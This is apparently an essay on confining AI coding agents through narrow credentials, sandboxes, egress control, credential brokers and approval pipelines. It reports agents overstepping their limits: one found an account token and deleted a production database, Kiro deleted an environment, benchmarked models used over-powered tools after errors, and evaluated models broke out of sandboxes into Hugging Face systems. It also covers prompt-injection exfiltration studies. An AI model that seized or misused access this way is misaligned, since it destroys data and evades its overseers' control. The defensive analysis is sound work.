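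Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

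Railway eventually recovered all the data from copies that the agent's call hadn't destroyed. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The old deletion route that the agent used had made the backups look unavailable. Railway now delays deleting backups as well. The recovery is a good argument for keeping at least one backup that no working credential can delete.

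When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards. But if the token had worked only in staging, a wrong guess like this should not have harmed production.

### A token for web addresses

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains. Crane says Railway didn't warn that the token could also delete production data, and that PocketOS would never have stored it had it known. Crane also says customers couldn't restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root".

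Railway disputes part of this. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, and Railway's guidance for agents adds what each is for:

| Level | What it reaches | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in every workspace the user belongs to | Personal scripts |
| Workspace token | One workspace | A team's automated jobs |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Deploying a particular service |
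| OAuth, a login through the browser | The workspaces or projects the user picks, at viewer, member or admin level | Apps that act for a user |

The PocketOS token was an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious, and that "the path of least resistance" gave more access than the work required.

Narrower tokens existed, so Crane is wrong about environments and resources. But the three kinds of token differ only in where they work, and Railway doesn't describe any way to let a token change domains without also letting it delete volumes. If the domains belonged to the production service, even the narrowest suitable token would have had to work in production, and it could probably have deleted the same database. It would have protected only PocketOS's other projects and environments. AWS has separate permissions for separate actions, so how narrowly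 a customer can restrict access depends partly on the provider.

Railway's help forum shows how people end up with broad tokens. In *API token doesn't work*, kkeril tested a new token by requesting the user's own name and email address, and got an error. According to Railway's guidance, this request works only with an account token, so a narrower token fails one of the first tests a person is likely to try. The accepted answer in that thread points to the setting for an account token, and the accepted answer to a similar error in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* also recommends one.

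Since the incident, Railway has improved its options for new credentials. Its guidance tells agents to choose "the narrowest token that does the job". Agents can also connect through OAuth, which gives them access tokens that last an hour and, according to Railway's *Scopes and user consent*, never exceed the user's own role. Old tokens are harder to deal with. Railway has added access groups, which limit the projects each team member can see, but *Access groups* warns that turning them on doesn't change what a workspace token can reach. The guidance also tells coding agents on a user's own machine to use Railway's command-line tool, which saves a login session there, leaving another credential on the disk that a later agent could find.

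A narrow credential also doesn't protect other systems' data if those systems don't enforce its limits. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway in October. The attacker obtained a credential that Railway meant only for building customers' software, but an internal system treated its holder as a trusted client and disclosed data from other builds. The attack as a whole exposed secrets from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway replaced the credential and restricted which services its build servers could contact, so that the network would also enforce the limit. It later cancelled every user token. Anyone who relies on a narrow credential should test it by trying some forbidden actions, because reading its policy won't show whether every system enforces it.

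### Kiro

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, was interrupted for 13 hours in mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers also hadn't needed a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required.

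Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and replied that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a person typing commands. It stressed that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

These accounts differ mainly about blame, but in both, someone had permission to do more than the job required. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have stopped the deletion, whether a person or an agent requested it. That doesn't tell us whether an agent is more likely than an engineer to choose deletion. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

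Amazon's explanation weakens the case for relying on narrow roles. The company designed the permission system and employs the people who know it best, yet it apparently didn't know how much one of its own roles allowed until something went wrong. A small company is unlikely to do better by taking more care.

The argument returned in March 2026, after outages in Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal note that mentioned a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause. According to Fortune (2026), it also said its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have", which is again an admission that someone's access was too broad.

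### Would confinement have prevented them?

For PocketOS, this depends on where the token was, and the accounts are vague. Crane doesn't say which file it was in, and Abdelwahab says only that the user had stored it locally. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* says the agent found it by scanning the code, but cites only Crane's post, which doesn't say that. The table covers the two most likely places.

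| Arrangement | PocketOS, token in the developer's home directory | PocketOS, token in the project folder | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Linux user | Prevented, if the directory is closed to other users | Prevented only if the file itself is closed to the agent | Not prevented, if the agent gets the same role |
| Rootless container with only the project mounted | Prevented | Probably not prevented | Not prevented, if the agent gets the same role |
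| VM with a Git copy of the project | Prevented | Prevented, unless someone had committed the token | Prevented only by leaving out the role, and then the agent can't make the change |
| Narrower credential | Prevented by a token that can't delete volumes, which Railway doesn't seem to have offered | The same | Prevented by a role that can't delete the environment |

If the token was in another project's folder, all three kinds of confinement would have worked, provided the agent had no access to that folder.

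The VM does best in the PocketOS case, partly because nobody has to recognise the danger in advance. PocketOS didn't know what its token could do, so it had no reason to replace or move it. A developer who copies a project into the VM with Git leaves behind the home directory and every uncommitted file, including credentials whose power nobody has understood. Narrowing permissions doesn't give this protection, because someone has to know that a credential exists before they can narrow it.

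Confinement alone wouldn't have been enough, though. The agent was working in staging and may have needed some access to Railway. A hurried developer could have put the same account token on the VM, and the agent could then have deleted the database from there. The agent should have had a project token for the staging environment and no way to find any other token.

Kiro better supports the case for narrow roles. Its job was to change a cloud system, and separate Linux users or containers can't limit what it does to that system once it has the role. An agent without a role could still write the change on a VM and leave a person to apply it. Amazon's new peer-review rule should catch some of the same mistakes while letting the agent keep its access.

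### How much unused access is there?

Excess permission is common well beyond these two companies. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of several clouds, which found that identities (people, programs and machines) used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that classed 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows as over-privileged. These workflows are automated jobs, such as testing each new version of a program.

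The 1% figure probably overstates the problem, because some unused permissions are still needed. An administrator may go years without using the permission to restore a backup. The GitHub figure is more relevant because workflows, like many agents, run without anyone watching. Workflows also do much the same thing every time, which should make their permissions far easier to predict than an agent's, yet their owners still hadn't cut them down. Neither figure measures the roles that companies give to agents.

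### What agents do with spare permissions

Excess permissions do no harm until someone uses them. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* called the PocketOS deletion an access control failure "enabled by unconstrained autonomy". This description puts part of the blame on the agent's choices, which researchers have begun to measure.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. Any of the six could complete the task alone, but three had more power than the task needed. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that can also open emails and files. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that the weaker tools were sufficient. The researchers made the weaker tools fail at first with temporary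 errors, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent five turns. They counted each task in which the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the weaker ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers, and under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tasks in cloud services and other infrastructure had some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

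About nine-tenths of GPT-5.2's bad choices came after an error. It chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but did so in another 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS agent similarly started looking for a token after a credential problem. The comparison is limited because the benchmark always supplies a weaker tool that works, and nobody has shown that the PocketOS agent had one.

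Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. The rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one of two models but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training that directly targeted least privilege worked better, sharply reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27% of tasks.

The low rates are encouraging, and newer models may do better. But an agent that rarely uses a powerful credential can still do so once in a year of work. Claude Opus 4.6, which deleted the PocketOS database with a single call, belongs to the same generation as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest rate.

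### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to narrow permissions while an agent works. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can gain more for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Each temporary permission uses part of a budget that refills gradually, and the agent sees how much it would use before choosing. A credential issuer outside the agent's control enforces these limits.

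The price per minute is:

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w measures how powerful a borrowed permission is. In the paper's example, reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. Each h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. When one of the three is present, s is 1.5. When two are present, s is 3, and the issuer refuses any request that would add the third.

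Suppose an agent has read public comments, which count as untrusted text, and has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a way to send data out, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, then adds write access for six more, uses 93 units, including a small addition for the second request. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

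The paper also simulates a prompt injection that tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains temporary access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, about 18 minutes after it begins. The issuer refuses to let it publish anything, even after that access ends, because the session has already read private data. This ban on combining private reads with publishing provides the main protection. A budget measured in minutes offers little protection when an agent can copy a repository in seconds, and the paper acknowledges that the budget limits exposure rather than harm.

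The scheme also assumes that the agent can act only through the issuer. PocketOS shows how hard this is to guarantee. A forgotten token on the disk has no price and no time limit, and the issuer doesn't know about it. Elastic permissions would therefore work best on a machine that starts without credentials.

Nobody has tested the whole scheme, but three of the people who proposed it and a colleague have tested showing agents how much privilege each tool carries. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 tasks on eight models and added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool. Premature use of powerful tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on four of the models the agents mostly tried every weaker tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. Labels worked better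 when combined with an instruction to prefer low privilege. With both, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

The follow-up also suggests that the original measure is too lenient. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18.0% of tasks but used one at some point in 87.3%, often after each weaker tool had failed once. A second try would have worked, although the agent couldn't have known that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a powerful tool but completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually reported the errors and stopped, which would have been the right response at PocketOS.

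*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* proposes computing permissions from each task's text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this text can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests beyond what the user intended. Software that narrows permissions automatically would spare busy administrators from doing it by hand, but it needs an upper limit that the task's text can't change.

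### Comparing incident rates

Comparing incident rates would settle much of this dispute. A company that runs many agents could randomly assign each task a broad role, a narrow role or no role, with a person making any cloud changes for the tasks with no role. Random assignment matters because careful teams are more likely to write narrow roles and would probably have fewer accidents anyway.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose a broad role leads to serious damage in one session in 10,000 and a narrow role halves that. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of sessions needed in each group is roughly:

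n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × 0.00015 / 0.00005² ≈ 470,000

Only a large company or a cloud provider could run that many. A smaller company could count the requests that a narrow role refused, which should be much more common than disasters, and have someone judge how many would have caused damage. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends also counting wrongful refusals and the burden on users, because otherwise a role that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

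Researchers could test the PocketOS question directly. They would give agents a disposable cloud account and a broken login, leave a powerful token in the home directory or the project folder, and count how often the agents found and used it under each arrangement. Parkinson and colleagues ran 13,600 simulated tasks on hosted models for about $118. Running the test on real machines would cost more, but probably still far less than losing a database.

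## Does confinement matter once secrets and network access are let in?

An agent on a perfectly isolated machine can still wipe out a company's cloud account if the machine holds an administrator's key and can reach the provider. Critics of confinement say this is the usual situation, because an agent needs some keys and some network access to do useful work. They argue that it hardly matters whether the agent has a user account, a container or a VM, since the key's permissions determine how much damage it can do. Tuttle (2026) applies the same argument to networks in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, writing that isolation without limits on outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences".

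### A container with a cloud key inside

Open Data Hub's *Podman Backend* describes a tool that fits the objection well. It starts a rootless Podman container, runs a coding agent in it with permission prompts off, and removes the container afterwards. If the agent uses Claude through Google's cloud, the tool mounts a Google Cloud credential in the container. The container also shares the host's network.

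| Part of the setup | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Rootless container | Reading the owner's other files | Reading everything mounted in it |
| Read-only credential | Changing the credential file | Reading, copying and using the key |
| Host networking | Nothing | Contacting the internet and the host's local services |
| Deleting the container afterwards | Leftover programs and files in the container | Using a key that has already been copied elsewhere |

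The key may also be far more powerful than the job requires. If the owner hasn't set one in the tool's settings, the tool looks where Google's command-line tool normally saves a developer's login. The agent only needs to call a model, but with that login it could probably do most of what the developer can do in Google Cloud. A service account allowed only to call the model would remove most of this risk without changing the container.

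Open Data Hub uses host networking so that the agent can reach the model and a monitoring program on the host. The objection that confinement matters little once an agent has secrets and network access applies to this setup. Open Data Hub also documents a second setup, based on NVIDIA's sandbox OpenShell, that avoids much of the problem by limiting the agent's network destinations and using a proxy to log in on its behalf.

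### Confinement decides which secrets an agent can find

Even the first setup, which gives the agent the work folder and one Google credential, hides the SSH keys, tokens and old settings files elsewhere in the home directory.

Those files often matter. The security company GitGuardian analysed 6,943 machines that malicious packages had compromised in the Shai-Hulud attacks. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked, according to The Hacker News (2026). That is about one working secret for every two machines, and each had copies in roughly eight places on the same machine. The secrets were unevenly spread, since GitGuardian counted more than 10 on 44% of the machines and more than 100 on 5%. Most of the machines were automated build servers, so these figures don't describe a typical laptop. On a sample of developers' machines, GitGuardian found an average of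 150 secrets, some of them in the history files of coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?*

GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, but the eight copies are a good argument for confinement whatever the exact averages are. Mounting only the project folder keeps every copy outside it away from the agent, while cleaning up by hand requires the owner to find them all.

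Keys can still end up on a separate machine, though. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents that a healthcare technology company ran on cloud VMs. An audit found 12 API keys in one agent's shell startup file, including a GitHub token and AWS credentials. Another agent's credential file was readable by every user on its VM. Confinement keeps out keys that nobody meant to share, but the owner has to control the keys that are shared, by limiting where the agent can connect or by storing them outside the agent's environment.

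### Egress control, step by step

Egress control limits which network destinations an agent can contact. A good system works roughly like this:

1. The sandbox starts with no route out, and the owner permits only the destinations the job needs.
2. All traffic has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox. Programs usually learn the proxy's address from environment variables, but *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out that a model can unset these. The network must therefore refuse any traffic that tries to go around the proxy.
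3. The proxy compares the name of each destination with a list of permitted domains.
4. The proxy looks up the numerical address for a permitted name. If the sandbox can look up names itself, the same list should apply, because even a lookup can carry information out.
5. The proxy checks the address before connecting. A permitted name can point to an internal address, such as another machine on the owner's network or the metadata service, so the proxy should refuse internal addresses unless the owner has approved them. Vercel lets customers block whole ranges of addresses, and these blocks override the list of permitted domains.

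*Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security rules, enforces the second step with a firewall rule on the agent's Linux user, much like the rule in the earlier alice example. Its list contains 205 domains. Before each run, automated probes check that forbidden connections fail and permitted ones work, and a failed check cancels the run. *Arctic-SWE*, which trains coding agents and has to stop them from downloading the answers, cancels a run if any of three metadata addresses responds. Anyone who writes their own firewall rules should copy these checks, because a faulty rule often looks the same as a working one.

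Telling the model not to leak data is much less effective than controlling its network access. *Silent Egress* (2026) used prompt injections to make an agent send data to an attacker. The attack worked every time without defences, and still worked in two-thirds of 30 runs when the model had stricter instructions. Network controls were effective as long as the attacker's domain was clearly outside the permitted list. Newer models resist injected text better, but a malicious package can send data without involving the model.

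### Claude Code's two boundaries

Claude Code's built-in sandbox for shell commands is off by default. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command on Linux has no network connection of its own and can reach the network only through a proxy on the host. The list of permitted domains starts empty, and Claude Code normally prompts the user when a command needs a new one. The proxy blocks a permitted domain if it points only to the user's own machine or to the metadata service. But it connects to private company addresses, so the owner has to keep internal domains off the list.

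File access is less strict. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, but it can read almost any file on the computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why file and network isolation depend on each other. Without network isolation, an agent compromised by prompt injection could read SSH keys and send them to an attacker. Without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access, for example by changing a file that another program later runs with full rights. The sandbox therefore blocks changes to some files even in the project folder, including Git hooks and Claude Code's settings.

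With the default read access, the domain list is the only thing keeping a readable SSH key from an attacker. A cautious user can set stricter rules in their personal settings file:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories": true
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["pypi.org", "files.pythonhosted.org"]
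    }
  }
}
```

The first setting hides the home directory and other users' files, apart from the project. `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, instead of running commands without it. `allowUnsandboxedCommands` stops Claude from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. The two domains let Python install packages.

People who switch off permission prompts also need the `strictAllowlist` setting. Without it, Claude Code lets their sandboxed commands contact domains that aren't on the allowlist.

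Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's file tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or VM to put everything behind one boundary.

### Leaks through permitted destinations

An allowlist that permits github.com permits all of GitHub, including repositories that belong to strangers. Anthropic and Docker warn that an agent could send private data out this way. The proxy normally checks only the site's name, because the rest of the traffic is encrypted, and some techniques can disguise the real destination. Tuttle adds that attackers can turn even a trusted package service into a relay.

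A proxy that decrypts the traffic can apply finer rules, such as allowing an agent to read one repository but blocking writes to another. The sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can then read everything the agent sends to that site, so it needs protection too.

Tuttle suggests allowing access to a package registry while trusted software sets up the project, then removing it before the agent's code runs. This is harder if the agent turns out to need another package halfway through a job. Where that is likely, the owner could instead keep private data out of the session.

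An internal service on a sandbox's allowlist can matter as much as a public website, because the sandbox can reach whatever that service can reach. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face from sandboxes without direct internet access.

According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI is responding to the incident by restricting its research clusters to approved network destinations. High-risk code must run in VMs and may not reach the internet even indirectly, apart from a service that supplies cached material for specific jobs. Two independent sets of network controls restrict this code, one at the sandbox and one for the wider cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that the code can still contact. A small company may not need two sets of controls, but it should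 check what each internal service on its list of approved destinations can reach.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker lets an agent use a key without holding it. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe this as granting a narrow action instead of handing over a key. The process has four steps:

1. The agent sends a request without the secret, or with a meaningless placeholder where the secret would go.
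2. The broker identifies the agent and checks the request against the owner's rules, such as which site it may contact and which operations it may perform there.
3. If the rules allow the request, the broker adds the secret and forwards it.
4. The broker returns the reply and records what happened.

A malicious package in the sandbox can then copy every file without getting a key that works elsewhere or after the sandbox shuts down.

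Encryption makes the second step harder, because the broker has to read the request. In Maiti's design, agents send requests to a local address, where a companion container adds the key. Vercel's firewall decrypts the relevant requests on the host, using a certificate authority it creates for the sandbox. Anthropic's cloud sessions offer "network secrets", keys that a proxy adds after a request has left the VM.

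Claude Code's local sandbox can do something similar. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real token. The user should list the sites that may receive each token, because the proxy otherwise adds the token to requests for every permitted domain. AWS keys are harder to handle because software uses the secret to sign each request. The proxy has to sign the request again, and it can't do this for some types of request, including streaming uploads.

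OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends a broker. It warns that moving a key from a secure store into the sandbox still exposes it to the agent's code. In OpenAI's design, one key remains readable inside the sandbox, but it can only connect the sandbox to OpenAI's service.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks using a broker above both checking the agent's configuration and locking down the network, because a tool that bypasses the broker has no secret to use. That ranking makes sense for protecting keys. But a broker does much less to stop the agent from sending out private files, so most owners also need the network limits.

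The published evidence that brokers work is thin. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, although they couldn't find the key in the sandbox's environment variables, in the usual credential files or in replies from three sites that repeat whatever they receive. All 16 checks passed. One request failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of it, but this exposed nothing. No one tried hard to break in during the test.

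### Agyn's separate containers

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that keeps secrets in separate containers. Each agent runs in a Kubernetes pod, a group of containers that share a network address. The agent's program gets one container, and each MCP server, which supplies a tool such as database access, gets another. Agyn normally gives the database password only to the database tool's container.

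The containers have separate files and process lists, so the agent can query the database tool but can't read the tool's password. A compromised tool can't read another tool's secrets either. Agyn also gives each agent its own cryptographic identity when the agent starts and deletes it when the agent stops. Internal services deny the agent access unless a rule permits it.

The containers in a pod ordinarily share a kernel, so a kernel flaw could expose the secrets in all of them. Agyn leaves stronger isolation to whoever configures the machines. It also doesn't yet enforce a hard spending limit. Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn's features with those of four other platforms but don't report any attempts to attack it.

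### Pushing to one branch of one repository

Suppose alice wants her agent to push its own work to GitHub instead of leaving a bundle for her to collect. It should be able to change only the branch `agent/fix-build` in the repository `acme/shop`. Git makes two main requests when it pushes:

```text
GET  /acme/shop.git/info/refs?service=git-receive-pack
POST /acme/shop.git/git-receive-pack
```

In a git push, the first request gets the list of existing branches from GitHub. The second sends the new commits, along with the name of each branch to change and its old and new commit. The repository's name is in the address, but the branch's name is in the body of the second request.

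NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* gives a proxy policy that permits these requests for a single repository. It doesn't restrict the branch, because its rules cover only the address and the type of request. Alice's broker has to read the list of branches in the body too. Its rules would then work like this:

| What the agent tries | Broker's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
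| Fetch `acme/shop` | Adds the token and forwards it | Permitted repository |
| Push to `agent/fix-build` | Adds the token and forwards it | Permitted branch |
| Push to `main` | Refuses | Wrong branch |
| Delete `agent/fix-build` | Refuses | Not an update |
| Push a tag | Refuses | Not a branch |
| Push to `acme/payroll` or a stranger's repository | Refuses | Wrong repository |
| Push harmful code to `agent/fix-build` | Adds the token and forwards it | The rules don't judge the code |

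Anthropic uses a broker for GitHub in its cloud sessions. The VM holds a credential that works only for that session, and a proxy swaps it for the real GitHub token. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* says the proxy accepts pushes only to the session's working branch. Anthropic's security page describes looser limits, with the proxy refusing deletions and tags while GitHub's own checks determine which branches the session can change. Those checks apply the repository's protection rules to the user's connected access, so if alice can bypass the rule protecting `main`, her agent can too. She should remove that exception or connect an account that doesn't have it.

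NVIDIA's tutorial puts the GitHub token in an environment variable inside the sandbox and has the user paste it into the conversation. The proxy limits how the agent can use the token from inside the sandbox, but a leaked copy would work anywhere. The sample policy has a separate rule for Python packages that appears to let Python programs reach all of github.com. Anyone who copies the policy should check whether this rule undoes the limit to one repository.

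### What a broker cannot stop

A broker can't stop an agent from misusing an action that the rules permit. An agent allowed to edit customer records can fill them with errors, and one allowed to send email can send a confidential file to the wrong person. In both cases the broker adds the secret and forwards the request as it should.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a broker, on a scale up to 25. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements, but it is reasonable to expect a broker to help most against stolen keys.

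A broker can sometimes make up for a provider's coarse permissions. Even if a token can both change web addresses and delete databases, the broker can refuse every deletion. This takes more work when a service receives all its operations at one address, because the broker has to read each request to see what it does. NVIDIA's policy does this for one of GitHub's interfaces, letting the agent create an issue but not delete a repository. Someone still has to write these rules correctly, and the same difficulty makes narrow cloud roles rare.

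Brokers also collect many secrets in one place. In an unrelated incident in 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications and advised affected customers to replace the secrets. A broker's owner should still give each key as few permissions as possible and be able to replace it quickly.

### Testing the objection

Kenney and colleagues think the most valuable next test would be to run an established set of prompt injections against agents that use a broker. A fuller trial would give the same agents the same tasks under four arrangements, with the key either in the sandbox or in a broker and the network either open or restricted. Researchers would count stolen keys, data sent to unapproved destinations and harm done through permitted actions. If the critics are right, total harm should be similar in all four, because agents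 would do most of it using access they were meant to have.

The trial would need far more than the 30 runs per condition in *Silent Egress*. If nothing leaks in n runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is about 3/n. Thirty clean runs therefore can't rule out a leak rate of one session in ten, and showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean runs.

Bounties can test the same boundaries by paying people to try to break them. Vercel's challenge offered rewards for getting past the firewall or retrieving a broker's credentials, even if the attacker never left the microVM. Yibelo found a way around the network restrictions, so it isn't safe to assume that either boundary is secure.

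Companies that run many agents could sort their incidents by whether the damage came through a key the agent found, a connection nobody approved, or an action the rules allowed. If most of the damage came through allowed actions, they would gain more from human review and being able to undo actions than from a stronger sandbox.

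## What work is lost, and what does confinement cost?

An agent on a confined machine can do most of a programmer's work, but critics say confinement prevents other jobs, such as renting hardware or repairing a live system. They also object to the time it takes to maintain the machine.

### Which jobs need the cloud API

| Job | On a confined machine | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and testing code | Works fully, unless a test needs a real cloud service | A test account with nothing else in it |
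| Data analysis | Works once someone copies the data in | Read-only access to one dataset, if it is too large to copy |
| Long experiments | Work if the machine is big enough and stays on | More machines, which a person allots in advance |
| Renting GPUs | Impossible | A person rents them |
| Deploying | The agent can write the change but not make it | A pipeline with its own credentials |
| Diagnosing a live failure | Possible only from copied logs | Read-only access to logs, with a person making the repair |

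The first three rows have a few exceptions. A Linux VM can't test native Mac apps, as Prasakis notes about SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs. Long experiments can outlast a hosted sandbox, since E2B's *Billing & limits* lists a maximum continuous running time for each plan. Data analysis suits confinement especially well. The agent rarely needs the internet once it has the data, so the owner can block all network access except to the model.

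Live failures are the hardest case. An agent with a read-only role can search the logs for the cause without being able to make things worse, although logs often contain customers' data. A person then has to be awake to make the repair. An agent that has to act alone at night needs some cloud permissions, preferably for a few actions agreed beforehand, such as restarting a service or returning to the previous version. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves, even with its automatic check switched on.

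### Plan, approve, apply

For deployments, the main workaround is to have the agent describe the change in a file and let a separate system carry it out. Terraform, a widely used tool from the company HashiCorp, works this way. Its files list the machines, databases and permissions that should exist, and Terraform works out what to create, change or delete to match them. With HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, the process runs as follows:

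1. The agent edits the Terraform files on its own Git branch. It needs no cloud credentials for this.
2. The agent, or a person acting for it, opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main code.
3. HCP Terraform compares the branch with what currently exists and adds a link to the resulting plan to the pull request.
4. A person reads the plan and merges the branch.
5. The merge starts a new run with a fresh plan. By default, the run waits until someone with permission clicks "Confirm & Apply".
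6. HCP Terraform makes the change with temporary credentials that the agent never sees, and keeps a record of the run.

The plan matters because a small edit can have a large effect. Suppose alice asks her agent to encrypt a database on AWS. The agent changes one word in a file, and the plan looks roughly like this:

```text
  # aws_db_instance.bookings must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "bookings" {
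      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

AWS can't encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform would delete it and create an empty one. Someone who read only the agent's edit could easily miss this. *TerraProbe* (2026), a study of AI-written repairs to Terraform files, recommends rejecting any repair to permissions or networks that can't produce a plan. It also recommends human review for powerful resources even when every automated check passes.

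HashiCorp's *UI and VCS-driven run workflow* warns that a pull request's plan may be wrong if the main branch has changed a lot since the agent started. The pull request also keeps its green tick if the plan succeeds but the change later fails.

HCP Terraform runs the agent's files to produce the plan, before anyone has approved them. It does not do this for pull requests from forks, because the files could contain malicious code or expose secrets, but that protection does not cover an agent's branch in the company's own repository. The planning step should therefore have read-only credentials, separate from those used to make changes.

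### Building the same thing on GitHub

A team can also build the pipeline with GitHub's automated workflows. GitHub gives each run a signed token that identifies the repository and branch, and AWS exchanges it for temporary keys if the token matches the role's conditions. These are safe conditions for alice's repository:

```json
"StringEquals": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
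  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:acme/shop:environment:prod"
}
```

The last line restricts the role to jobs in the `prod` environment, where alice can require a reviewer. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 also need ID numbers in that line. GitHub's documentation includes a looser example that ends in an asterisk and accepts any branch. An agent that can push a branch could then add a workflow to that branch and get the role without anyone's approval.

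According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, private repositories need the Enterprise plan for required reviewers, so many small companies can't require reviews there. Administrators can bypass the review by default, and the person who starts a deployment can also approve it unless someone turns this off. That second default lets an agent approve its own job if it works under alice's GitHub account and can use her access to approve deployments. An agent should have a separate account that isn't on the list of reviewers.

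InfoQ (2026) reports that Pulumi, a competitor of HashiCorp, has a similar agent that previews changes and opens pull requests for people to review. Pulumi's agent works within the permissions of the user who started it, whereas HashiCorp recommends giving an agent its own identity, limited to one project.

### Where approval is too slow

HashiCorp, which sells tools for checking infrastructure code, says AI has moved the bottleneck from writing that code to checking and approving it. The claim is plausible. An agent that finishes a change at midnight may wait until morning for a reviewer, and while one plan waits for confirmation, HCP Terraform can't start another run in the same workspace. On GitHub, a job awaiting approval fails after 30 days, according to *Reviewing deployments*.

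The process works worst for jobs that involve trial and error. An agent looking for the best way to divide a training job among GPUs might try twenty arrangements in an afternoon, and reviewers are unlikely to want to read a plan for each one.

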